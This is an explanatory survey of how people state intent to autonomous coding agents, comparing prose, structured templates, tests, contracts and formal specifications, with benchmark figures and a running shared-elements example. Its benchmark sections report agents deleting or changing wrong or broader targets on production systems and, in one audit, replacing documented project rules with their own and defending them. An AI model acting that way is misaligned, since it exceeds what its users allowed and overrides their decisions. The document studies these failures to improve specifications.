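# Stating intent to autonomous coding agents: prose, structured formats, tests, contracts and formal specifications

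## What a specification for a coding agent has to do

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop, with little or no human approval of individual steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The intent of a person who hands work to such an agent covers what the software should do and what must not happen along the way. The agent has no direct access to that intent, so it works from a specification, which is any written statement of the intent, from a one-line request to a logical formula.

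Many software engineers use the word "specification" more narrowly, and they disagree about what it covers. At a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, some participants reserved it for documents that describe how a program should behave, while others counted nearly everything a software project produces, including code. Chechik, Kang and colleagues report in *Specification Engineering* that the group stopped looking for a definition and agreed to ask about a specification's properties instead: whether it is formal, whether people can read and change it, and what purpose it serves.

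### How an agent works from an instruction

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent works. A program sends the model the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command, or a message for the user. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model produces a message, which may report finished work or ask the user a question. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

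Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same loop into gathering context, acting and verifying. If told to fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. A person can ask for a plan first, in a mode where the agent reads the project and proposes an approach without editing the source files. Otherwise, few steps wait for approval. Interactive terminal sessions now default to a mode where a separate classifier blocks risky actions and allows the rest.

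The agent therefore makes many decisions that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. People use agents to hand off execution, but the roughly 30% of planning decisions left to the agent are more delicate because they concern what the person wanted.

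Where the specification leaves such a choice open, the agent usually has to guess. *CONTRA* (2026), a paper on when agents should ask questions, warns that an agent may silently adopt one plausible reading and that later work then builds on it, so a mistake becomes harder to correct the longer it goes unnoticed. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents given instructions about running software systems do sometimes ask, and sometimes stop without doing the task or asking about it. An agent can also lose a choice that the person did state. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost. It advises keeping lasting rules in a file.

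### Intent, specification and program

Errors can enter when a person turns intent into a specification, and again when the agent turns the specification into a program. Requirements engineering, the study of how to establish what a system is for, made this distinction long before coding agents existed. In a 1997 paper, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson describe requirements, specifications and knowledge of the surrounding world.

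Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, uses a locked door to illustrate the difference between a requirement and a specification. The requirement is that only authorised people get in. A computer cannot directly detect whether someone is authorised, so the specification is that the door unlocks when someone enters a valid password. That works in an office where people keep their passwords to themselves. In a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, the same program still meets its specification, but unauthorised people can get in. Easterbrook uses "verification" for checking a solution against the stated problem, and "validation" for checking the stated problem against real-world needs. The care home's program would fail validation even though it meets its specification.

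Both kinds of error occur in practice. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories and used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. They found 16,118 episodes, each of which could have several labels. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of them, and in 44.10% of those misreadings the developer had left something important out of the prompt. For example, one developer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built infinite scrolling.

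Misreadings that trace to a gap in the prompt thus make up roughly 12% of all episodes. Errors in turning the specification into a program were more common. The agent violated a constraint that the developer had stated in 38.33% of episodes and wrote faulty code in 17.82%, and a better specification might not have prevented either. These shares are approximate, since the model's labels for causes matched those of human experts only 72% of the time. They also leave out wrong guesses that the developer missed or fixed by hand without comment, so the true share of errors that begin with a gap in the prompt could be much higher.

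### A small task and its gaps

Two natural programs can both satisfy the request "Return the elements shared by two lists" and still return different results. Given the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], one program goes through the first list, keeps whatever also occurs in the second, and returns [2, 2]. The other converts both lists to sets, which hold each value once, and returns what the sets have in common, which is [2].

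*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses almost the same request to show how a few examples can expose the choice of whether to keep repeats. The research system TiCoder generates possible tests and has the user accept or reject each one. In the paper's example, the user agrees that [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3], but rejects [2, 2] as the answer for two lists that each contain 2 twice. TiCoder then discards the candidate programs that keep repeats.

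Order is open as well. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], a program that follows the first list returns [4, 5] and one that follows the second returns [5, 4]. The request also leaves open what happens when a list is empty: the function could return an empty list or report an error. A prose specification that closes these gaps takes a few more sentences:

> Write a function that takes two lists of integers and returns a list of the values that occur in both. Each shared value appears once in the result, however often it occurs in the inputs. The order of the result does not matter. If either list is empty, or the lists have nothing in common, return an empty list. Do not change the input lists.

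The sentence about order also records a decision, which is to let the agent choose. A specification is underspecified only where it leaves open something the person cares about, so it doesn't need to settle details such as the name of a loop variable.

### Three jobs

A specification for an agent has to state the task, include a check a machine can run, and let a person review the work later. According to Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code, an agent stops when the work looks done, and without a check to run, it has no other signal that it has finished. If it has a test suite or a build to run, it can read the result and keep editing until the check passes. Anthropic recommends that a specification list the files and interfaces the work will touch, say what the agent should leave alone, and close with an end-to-end check of the finished feature. It also recommends having the agent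 show its evidence, such as the test output, because a reviewer can read that faster than repeat the check.

The prose about shared elements works well as an instruction, and a reviewer can read it a year later without training, but a machine can't run it against the code. Tests give a result in seconds, but both the reader and the agent have to work out the general rule from the examples. A logical formula can cover every case and still be hard to understand for the people who must approve it. Chechik and colleagues report an experiment, presented by Shahar Maoz at the Dagstuhl seminar, in which 181 participants worked through Boolean formulas (statements built from "and", "or" and "not"). Removing negations and using fewer operators were among the changes that most improved their understanding. So a reviewer can understand one formula and misread another that is logically equivalent.

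### Five forms, and an ordering by coverage

People give agents specifications in five main forms.

- Prose states the intent in ordinary sentences.
- A structured document puts such statements under fixed headings or into named fields, for instance in a template or a YAML file; tools for "spec-driven development" produce documents of this kind.
- Tests give particular inputs together with the results they should produce.
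- Contracts attach conditions to a piece of code: what must hold before it runs, after it runs, or always.
- A formal specification states its conditions in a language with exact logical meaning, so that a verifier, a program that checks proofs, can establish that the code meets them for all permitted inputs.

Lahiri orders the checkable forms of specification by how much of a program's behaviour they cover. Tests cover the least. Code contracts come next; these are conditions written in an ordinary programming language and checked while the program runs. Logical contracts, written in languages such as Dafny and Verus, come third; their conditions can cover all values at once, and a verifier must check them. Domain-specific languages cover the most; each is a notation for one narrow kind of problem, in which the specification is complete enough for a tool to generate the code. In his example,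 3DGen, AI agents translated the prose standards for 20 network formats into such a language, and a compiler then produced provably correct programs for reading those formats.

Lahiri leaves prose and structured requirements off this scale because he considers them informal and uncheckable. He treats the levels as complementary. For example, tests can expose a bad contract, and contracts can supply the conditions that a larger proof needs.

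### Testing, checking at run time and proving

A specification describes what the code should do. Checking whether the code does it is a separate activity, and there are three main ways to do it. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison exact by treating a specification as the set R of all input-output pairs that it accepts. A program p is correct if, for every valid input x, the pair (x, p(x)) belongs to R.

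Testing tries this for a finite number of inputs. The two programs for shared elements give the same result on [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and on any other lists without repeats, so a test suite that uses only such lists cannot distinguish them, however many tests it has.

A run-time check is a condition inside the program that the computer evaluates at every call, including in daily use. It can catch a fault on an input that nobody thought to test, but only once that input arrives, and it slows the program down.

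Before the program runs, a proof establishes that the condition holds for every valid input. It does not cover other inputs, so if the specification permits only non-empty lists, the program may do anything with an empty one.

All three methods compare the program with the specification. Only the user can judge whether the specification matches their intent, so someone has to ask them, and Lahiri regards this as the main bottleneck.

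### Sound and complete specifications

A specification can fail to match the person's intent by being too strict or too lax. It is sound if it rejects no correct program, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. Let I be the set of input-output pairs that the person would accept, and S the set that the specification accepts. The specification is sound if S includes all of I, and complete if S includes nothing outside I. A specification with both properties is called faithful, and in that case S and I are equal.

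Nobody can list the whole of I, so researchers estimate both properties from examples. Suppose someone collects ten inputs with correct outputs, then alters a copy of each output to make it wrong. A specification that accepts all ten correct outputs is sound as far as these examples go. If it rejects six of the wrong outputs and accepts the other four, its completeness is 0.6.

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) reports that score for a formal specification that GPT-4 wrote for the shared-elements task and that human reviewers rated strong. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists and no element to appear twice. For the lists whose shared elements are 4 and 5, it correctly rejected [6] but accepted [4] alone and [5] alone, because it did not require the result to contain all the shared elements.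 A verifier could therefore prove that a program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. A single test, in which [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] must give [2, 3], would catch that program. Lahiri's ordering therefore describes what each form can cover, and a careless formula may cover less than one good test.

Tests can also be too strict. When order does not matter, a test that requires exactly [4, 5] is unsound because it rejects a correct program that returns [5, 4].

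A completeness score depends on which altered outputs are used. The same specification would have scored 1.0 if every alteration to the shared-elements results had added a number from outside the lists. In *VERINA*, a set of programming tasks with formal specifications, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) choose these outputs more carefully. Their sample task is to remove one element from a list, and its specification has three conditions, which cover the length of the result, the elements before the removed one and the elements after it. For each condition, they supply a wrong output that breaks it.

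Some researchers swap the two words. Agarwal and colleagues and Ye and colleagues call a specification sound when it accepts no incorrect program and complete when it accepts every correct one. The swap has a basis in logic, where a proof system is sound when it proves nothing false, and a specification that accepts incorrect programs looks like a similar failure. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) uses the words as Lahiri does.

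### Format and content

A specification has a format, which is the notation it uses, and content, which is the decisions it records. Changing one often changes the other, so when one specification works better than another, it is hard to tell whether the format or the content made the difference.

A structured template can help an agent by making a person take a decision that the prose request skipped. Suppose a team gives an agent the one-line request for shared elements, and the agent handles repeats wrongly. The team then switches to a YAML template with a field called "duplicates", somebody fills it in, and the agent gets it right. A plain sentence about repeats might have worked as well, so the result doesn't show that agents understand YAML better than English. To test the effect of format, an experimenter has to write the same decisions in both notations. Experiments on missing information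 test the effect of content by keeping the notation fixed and adding or removing a decision.

Imprecise wording makes it harder to separate a specification's content from its notation. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents ask for clarification, makes clear programming tasks unclear in several ways. One set of instructions removes the specific logic from the task, which changes its content. Another keeps the logic but makes the language imprecise. The task is still written in English prose and still appears to include every decision, but a phrase such as "handle repeats sensibly" barely records a decision.

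## Writing intent in ordinary language

A person can write a vague instruction in prose, such as "handle repeats sensibly", as quickly as a precise one, such as "each shared value appears once". Neither takes any training to write or read. Prose can also carry reasons and priorities. If a developer writes, "This script runs once a month on a few hundred rows, so keep it readable and don't optimise it," an agent can apply that reason to many choices the developer never listed. To explain why a test exists, a programmer has to add a comment, which is also prose.

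### Leaving things out

Prose is short largely because writers omit things. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, sort these omissions by whether the speaker cares about the missing detail. Someone who asks for "any reasonable color scheme" doesn't care which one they get. A manager who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment" cares how it goes but trusts the engineer's judgement. Other people find out what they want only when they see a result they dislike. The wording is often the same in all these cases, so an agent may assume it can choose a detail freely when the person has a firm view about it.

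Wagner and colleagues also work out when prose stops being the shorter option. Let σ be the information, in bits, that the finished program must share with the one the person has in mind. It is low when many programs would do and high when only one exact program would. A prose description needs at least σ + Δ bits, where Δ is the extra length that comes from using a general-purpose language for a specialised subject. Writing the program directly takes H + R bits however little of it the person cares about. Here H is the information in the complete program, and R is the redundancy of the programming language. Prose can therefore be shorter only while

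σ < H + R − Δ.

With invented values of H = 100, R = 10 and Δ = 30, prose can be shorter for any σ below 80, but not for 80 or above.

The theorem concerns only length. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that learning a formal language also takes effort, which may raise the threshold. They also compare prose with finished code, which fixes every detail. A formal specification can leave details open too, for example by allowing the shared elements in any order, so the theorem doesn't show that prose has an advantage over formal specifications on loosely defined tasks.

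### Dijkstra's objection

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that people who wanted to program in ordinary language were wrong to blame formal notation for their difficulties. They hoped that a machine that understood English or Dutch would take over part of the work. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra (1978) argued that communicating across an interface is itself work, so changing the interface can increase the work on both sides. He therefore preferred "narrow interfaces".

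His second argument is that formal texts exclude a great deal of nonsense, because each step is legitimate only if it obeys a few simple rules. Dijkstra pointed to the history of mathematics, which in his account stalled while the Greeks conducted it in words and pictures and advanced once Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole had supplied symbols. He wrote that the "naturalness" of ordinary language comes down to the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". The request to return the elements shared by two lists is a mild example. It sounds complete, and most people wouldn't notice the question of how to handle repeats until they had to write the program.

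Haldar's *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding* accepts Dijkstra's view of the strengths of formal notation but disputes how much software needs those strengths. Operating systems and compilers have a clear notion of correctness. For a typical business application, product managers already write the specification in prose, engineers turn it into code, and both discover what counts as correct by building, testing and changing the product. If prose is the starting point anyway, an agent that produces a version quickly lets them find out sooner what is correct.

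Another reply to Dijkstra is that coding agents differ from the computers he was writing about, which carry out a nonsensical instruction as faithfully as a sensible one. A coding agent can read the surrounding project, work out what a vague phrase probably refers to, and ask when it can't tell. Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to make as to use. Companies have since made them, but how hard they are to use depends on how well they infer what the user means and how reliably they ask for clarification.

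### When the target is unclear

UnderSpecBench, the benchmark in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measures what agents do with harmless but incomplete instructions about running software systems. It has 69 task families, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. The benchmark varies the wording of each instruction along three lines:

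- how clearly it states the intended action (four levels)
- how precisely it identifies the target, from a full name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects (four levels)
- how far the action reaches, either a contained development system or a shared production system (two levels)

That makes 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The environment and the correct action stay the same across versions, so differences in behaviour come from the wording. A hand-written checker compares the system before and after each run and records whether the agent did the right thing, touched a wrong object, or did something broader or more destructive than the task required. The last two outcomes count as crossing a boundary.

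The agents ran with confirmation switched off, so no person could stop a command. The paper's abstract states that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, but this range counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all scored runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

| Agent and model | Acted | Crossed a boundary (all runs) | Crossed a boundary (runs with action) | Asked the user (all runs) |
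|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

Which set-up looks worst depends on whether the rate is calculated over all prompts or only those where the agent acted. Codex was the most likely to cross a boundary when it acted, but DeepSeek-v4 crossed more boundaries overall because it acted on most prompts and almost never asked.

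The paper gives no separate rate for fully explicit instructions. The closest figure covers every prompt that named the target exactly, including those that were vague about the action. When the agent acted on these prompts, 67.9% of runs were safe and about 32% crossed a boundary. Fully explicit prompts presumably did better, but by an unknown amount.

Vagueness about the target reduced safety the most. When the prompt was vaguest about the target, only 8.6% of the runs in which agents acted were safe, and 75.1% involved touching a wrong object, up from 9.6% when the prompt named the target. Agents typically found a plausible object nearby and acted on it. Vagueness about the action mattered less, lowering the safe share from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents acted almost as often on shared production systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained systems (65.5%).

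The harm also depends on what the agent can reach. Overreach was most common in work on traffic, deployment and infrastructure, where one setting affects many things. The rates there were 59.8% and 77.2%, against at most 37.6% for other kinds of work. All these figures come from simplified systems in containers and mostly from small models, so they don't predict how often a frontier agent would cause an incident in a company that reviews its commands. The comparison between wordings is more informative, and it suggests that naming the exact object is the easiest way for users to protect themselves.

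### Missing goals and missing prohibitions

An instruction can omit more than its target. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared gaps in the goal, in the context (such as which data source to use) and in the constraints on what the agent may do in *AM-BENCH*. They wrote a full version of each of 48 tasks and six incomplete ones, in which one of the three was either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, for example, the full version specifies a line count, the version with an ambiguous goal specifies only a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file but not what to produce. They ran five models in four harnesses (the programs that supply a model's context and run its tools), with three runs for each combination of task version, model and harness, or 20,160 runs in total.

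| Instruction | Completed the task | Kept the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal usually leads to visibly unfinished work. When constraints were missing, the agents finished just as often, but every finished run broke a rule. Nobody had told the agents the rules, and the benchmark had given them tools that break those rules, so this result doesn't show that they were careless. The same systems kept the rules in 98.7% of runs when the instruction included them, which shows how much depended on writing them down. These were short tasks with a five-minute limit. In the long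 real sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, violations of stated constraints were the most common complaint, so stating a rule once may not be enough there.

Questions did little to close this gap. On incomplete instructions, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs, and agents in the other three harnesses asked in 8.5% to 10.7%. Nobody answered the questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the full instruction. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, and from 0 to 3.2% when constraints were missing.

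In UnderSpecBench, agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but there was no such steady rise as the action became vaguer or the possible damage larger. This suggests that people need to state prohibitions without waiting to be asked. An agent can notice that three branches fit the phrase "the old one" and ask which is meant, but it has no visible gap to ask about when a prohibition is unwritten.

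### How well agents ask, and when

An agent that asks for clarification may still ask poor questions. *ClarEval* tested eleven agents on 2,250 unclear tasks, each missing a goal, some technical conditions or a precise term. The agents were told to seek clarification, so the scores measure how well they question a user when encouraged to. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing conditions, taking an average of 1.49 turns for each one it recovered, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and took 2.40 turns. GPT5-Coder tended to group its questions in one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the data type, wait for the answer, and only then identify that it also needed the sort order.

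In the same paper, GPT-4o, by now an old model, solved 89% of the tasks when everything was clarified and 9% when it had to write code from the unclear version without asking questions. Vague terms lowered the success rate slightly more than missing information did, to 6.7% compared with roughly 10%.

Timing matters as well. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents incomplete tasks and then supplied the missing information at fixed points, after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. They reasoned that an answer loses value as the agent commits itself. If C(t) is the share of actions up to time t that depended on the missing information, then

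value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

A goal shapes nearly every action the agent takes, so an answer to a question about the goal should quickly become less useful as the agent works. An input such as a file name affects fewer steps, and the agent may find it by searching.

The results on MCP-Atlas, a set of short tool-use tasks, fit this prediction. The share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in three tries was 0.80 with the full instruction and 0.40 with the goal left unclear. Supplying the goal after 10% of the work gave 0.78, after 30% gave 0.50, and after 70% gave 0.39, which is no better than never supplying it. Supplying information about inputs still helped slightly until about halfway through the work.

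The paper's results on SWE-Bench Pro, the only one of its three benchmarks devoted to repairing code, don't support the abstract's stronger claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. There, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work scored 0.71, against 0.46 for those that never learned it. For constraints, the scores were 0.68 and 0.56. The samples were small, with 12 to 31 task-model pairs for each kind of information, but late clarification still looks worthwhile for code repair.

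Gulati and colleagues also recorded when models asked questions unprompted in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Even the models that asked did so too late to get most of the benefit of clarifying an unclear goal. GPT-5.2 asked in more sessions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but completed fewer, 3% compared with 11%, although the two models differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to the questions.

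An agent can also ask too many questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that excess questions waste the user's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant material, which can cancel the benefit of the useful answers. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, penalizes an agent for repeating a question, asking about something the task already states, or asking three or more questions with little resulting improvement.

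An agent can choose which questions to ask by checking whether the answer would change the program. *CONTRA* generates programs for different answers to a possible question and compares their behaviour. With the same underlying model, it found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code and scored higher on a measure that penalises needless ones. In the shared-elements task, an agent using this check would ask about repeats but not about variable names.

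### Instructions as evidence

Users can't always answer, because they may not know what the task requires. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, give the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a way to retry the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and that only the response got lost, so a literal implementation charges customers twice. The owner didn't mention double charging because they hadn't thought of it.

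Liu and colleagues propose that an agent should treat the instruction as evidence of the outcome the user wants, and combine it with evidence from the code, records and test runs. In 100 real sessions they examined, 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added afterwards, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project.

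The TiGanEval benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements. An agent can discover all five in the project, but the user's first instruction covers at most two. The success rates of the eight strongest models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they received this instruction instead of a full specification. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. The share of requirements met on the first attempt was 16 to 34 points higher when models were prompted to treat the instruction as evidence than when they were prompted to follow it literally.

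The approach lets the agent depart from what someone wrote, and agents misuse that freedom. Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed runs and found that in 25 the agent had replaced a documented project rule with its own and defended it through repeated attempts. In 10 others, the agent made the opposite mistake and implemented the owner's wrong belief even though the records contradicted it. The 25 overrides concerned project documents, but an agent allowed to correct a user's mistaken belief may also "correct" a deliberate choice. Inferring a target is also dangerous, since agents in UnderSpecBench that inferred the target from its surroundings were usually wrong.

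An agent can reasonably infer additional requirements from the project, but it should follow every target and prohibition that the person stated. If the evidence conflicts with one of those, the agent should report the conflict before acting. An unwanted check in the payment code is easy to remove, but a deleted database may be impossible to recover.

### Finding the gaps before work starts

The results above suggest a procedure in three steps. It begins with the writer, who names the action, the target, the limits and the forbidden effects. "Clean up the old login branch" contains an action and a vague target. A fuller version might read:

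> Delete the remote branch `login-2024` in the `shop` repository. Do not delete any other branch or use a force option. If the branch contains commits that are not in `main`, stop and tell me. Do not change any files.

Templates can prompt a writer for the same four things, but plain sentences are enough to record them.

Next, the agent restates the task before it changes anything, and the person corrects the restatement. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests such an exchange, in which a simulated client confirms or corrects the agent's proposed interpretations before development starts. A paraphrase such as "I will return the common elements" is of little use because it preserves the original ambiguity. It is better to ask for the agent's assumptions, what it will leave alone, and the result it would give for one or two awkward inputs. This step exposes only what the agent has thought about. When Liu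 and colleagues had three models write a plan before starting, none succeeded more often, partly because the models stopped exploring too early and their plans omitted the same requirements.

In the last step, two agents implement the same text without seeing each other's work, and the person compares how the two programs behave. This can reveal a gap in the text even if the agent doesn't notice it. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) proposes this comparison as a test of whether a specification is clear enough to replace code as the document a team maintains.

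Monperrus's specification describes a small coding agent in 926 words. A language model wrote the specification, which covers the command-line interface, how the agent handles conversations and errors, and the loop in which it calls tools. Monperrus gave it to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, with a one-line prompt, and Claude Code produced a Python program that worked without edits. He then gave the same specification and prompt to the new agent, which also wrote a working agent. He concludes that engineers should review and improve the specification and treat the code as something they can regenerate.

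The experiment provides limited evidence about the specification. Coding agents are a familiar kind of program, and the models that implemented the specification may have filled its gaps in the same way as the model that wrote it would have. Monperrus checked both programs against the specification by hand but reports no systematic comparison of their behaviour. He also leaves open whether the method works for much longer specifications.

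Other work supports the comparison itself. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that ambiguous requirements make programs vary more, both between models and between one model's repeated attempts. It recommends clarifying the requirement first when the programs differ widely. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) used models to find gaps in the specifications of six network protocols, then tested two independently built implementations. The implementations behaved differently in 60 cases. In 32 they took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected. In 16 they ended up in different internal states, which only a later operation revealed, and in the remaining 12 they sent inconsistent notifications.

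### Comparing two programs for the shared elements

Suppose two agents receive the request "Return the elements shared by two lists". Agent A writes:

```python
def shared(a, b):
    return [x for x in a if x in b]
```

Agent B crosses off each match so that it can't count the same element twice:

```python
def shared(a, b):
    result = []
    for x in a:
        if x in b:
            result.append(x)
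            b.remove(x)
    return result
```

The person runs both on the same inputs, with fresh copies of the lists each time, and records the results and the state of the lists afterwards.

| Lists | A returns | B returns | Second list after A | Second list after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] | [2, 3, 4] | [4] |
| [2, 2, 2] and [2, 2] | [2, 2, 2] | [2, 2] | [2, 2] | [] |
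| [5, 4] and [4, 5] | [5, 4] | [5, 4] | [4, 5] | [] |
| [] and [1] | [] | [] | [1] | [1] |

The lists of 2s show that even "keep the repeats" has two readings. A keeps every copy in the first list, while B keeps only as many as it can pair with copies in the second. These inputs would also make a good test, because the candidate programs disagree on them. The last two columns show that B has the side effect of emptying the caller's list as it works, which a comparison of return values alone would have missed on ordinary inputs.

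The person has to decide what to do about each difference. They can add "each shared value appears once" and "do not change the input lists", then have both agents start again from the new text. Some differences don't need fixing. For example, if the revised text doesn't specify an order, the person should sort both results before comparing them.

Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. Both programs follow the order of the first list, so comparing them would never have raised the question of order. An agent built on a different model might have used sets and returned [4, 5] for the third pair of lists.

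## Adding structure: templates, requirement syntax, YAML and interface descriptions

Someone writing a specification in plain paragraphs has to remember every decision unaided. A structured format makes missing decisions easier to notice and lets ordinary software read parts of the document and act on them. Several experiments have also tested whether agents understand structured text better than plain paragraphs.

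### Headings, requirement sentences and scenarios

The lightest structure is a set of headings. Many agent instruction files use Markdown, a plain-text notation in which a line that starts with `##` is a heading. In Markdown, the prose specification for the shared-elements task could look like this:

```markdown
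## Purpose
Return the values that occur in both of two lists of integers.

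## Output
- Each shared value appears once, however often it occurs in the inputs.
- The order of the result does not matter.

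## Edge cases
- If either list is empty, or nothing is shared, return an empty list.

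## Must not
- Change the input lists.
```

The version with headings records the same decisions as the prose version, but a writer who left "Edge cases" blank would see the gap.

The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, or EARS, goes further and fixes the shape of each sentence. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, uses the pattern "WHEN [condition/event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [expected behavior]". EARS also has a pattern without a trigger, for rules that always hold. The running task needs both:

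> WHEN the function receives two lists of integers, THE FUNCTION SHALL return each value that occurs in both, once, in any order.
>
> WHEN the lists have no value in common, THE FUNCTION SHALL return an empty list.
>
> THE FUNCTION SHALL NOT change the input lists.

The pattern makes the writer pair each response with its trigger, which suits software that reacts to users or sensors better than a function that only computes a result. A requirement can follow the pattern and still be ambiguous, although Kiro's documentation calls EARS requirements unambiguous. For example, "WHEN a list contains repeats, THE FUNCTION SHALL handle them sensibly" follows the pattern exactly but doesn't define "sensibly". Even Kiro's own example, about showing errors when a user submits a form with invalid data, doesn't define what counts as invalid.

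A Given/When/Then scenario describes one concrete case, with a starting state, an event and the expected result:

```gherkin
Scenario: A shared value is repeated
  Given the lists [2, 2, 2] and [2, 2]
  When the function compares them
  Then it returns [2]
  And both lists are unchanged
```

This leaves less doubt about repeats than a sentence would, but the reader has to infer the general rule. OpenSpec, a format for specifications that agents use, therefore combines rules with scenarios. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes its layout as a statement of purpose followed by requirements, each with a keyword such as MUST, SHOULD or MAY and with scenarios as examples. The keywords separate binding rules from preferences, which ordinary prose often fails to do.

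### YAML and what a schema can check

YAML is a plain-text notation for named fields and their values. A YAML specification for the running task might read:

```yaml
function: shared
element_type: integer
repeats: once
order: any
no_match: empty_list
change_inputs: false
may_edit:
  - src/shared.py
  - tests/test_shared.py
```

A schema is a machine-readable rule for which fields a document must have and which values they may take. This one covers four of the fields above:

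```yaml
type: object
required: [repeats, order, no_match, may_edit]
properties:
  repeats:
    enum: [once, as_in_first_list, paired]
  order:
    enum: [any, first_list, second_list, ascending]
  no_match:
    enum: [empty_list, error]
  may_edit:
    type: array
    items: {type: string}
    minItems: 1
```

A program called a validator compares the document with the schema before the agent starts. If the schema requires `repeats` and nobody filled it in, the validator reports the missing field. It also rejects `repeats: sensible`, because that value isn't on the list. But the schema doesn't define `change_inputs`, so a misspelt `chnage_inputs` would pass unless the schema forbids unknown fields.

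The validator can't check whether a permitted value is the right one. `repeats: paired` is valid even if the person wanted each value once. The validator also can't check whether the writer and the agent interpret a field the same way. If the field were `duplicates: false`, one reader might think the result contains no duplicates, and another that the inputs never do. A short prose comment beside the field would resolve that.

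Schemas can also fail to match what their writers intended. *ConCodeEval* (Kammakomati, Pimparkhede et al., 2024), a study of how well language models follow schemas, describes one example schema as requiring an array of one to seven even numbers. The schema puts its conditions under the keyword `contains`, which requires only that one to seven elements satisfy them and doesn't restrict the others. The list `["x", 2]` would therefore pass.

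### Describing a web service with OpenAPI

OpenAPI is a standard format for describing a web service: the addresses it responds to, the data each request must contain, and the possible responses. If the shared-elements function ran as a small web service, its description could be:

```yaml
openapi: 3.0.3
info: {title: Shared elements, version: "1.0"}
paths:
  /shared:
    post:
      summary: Return the values that occur in both lists
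      requestBody:
        required: true
        content:
          application/json:
            schema:
              type: object
              required: [a, b]
              properties:
                a: {type: array, items: {type: integer}}
                b: {type: array, items: {type: integer}}
      responses:
        '200':
          description: Each shared value once, in any order
          content:
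            application/json:
              schema:
                type: array
                items: {type: integer}
                uniqueItems: true
        '400':
          description: A list is missing or contains a non-integer
```

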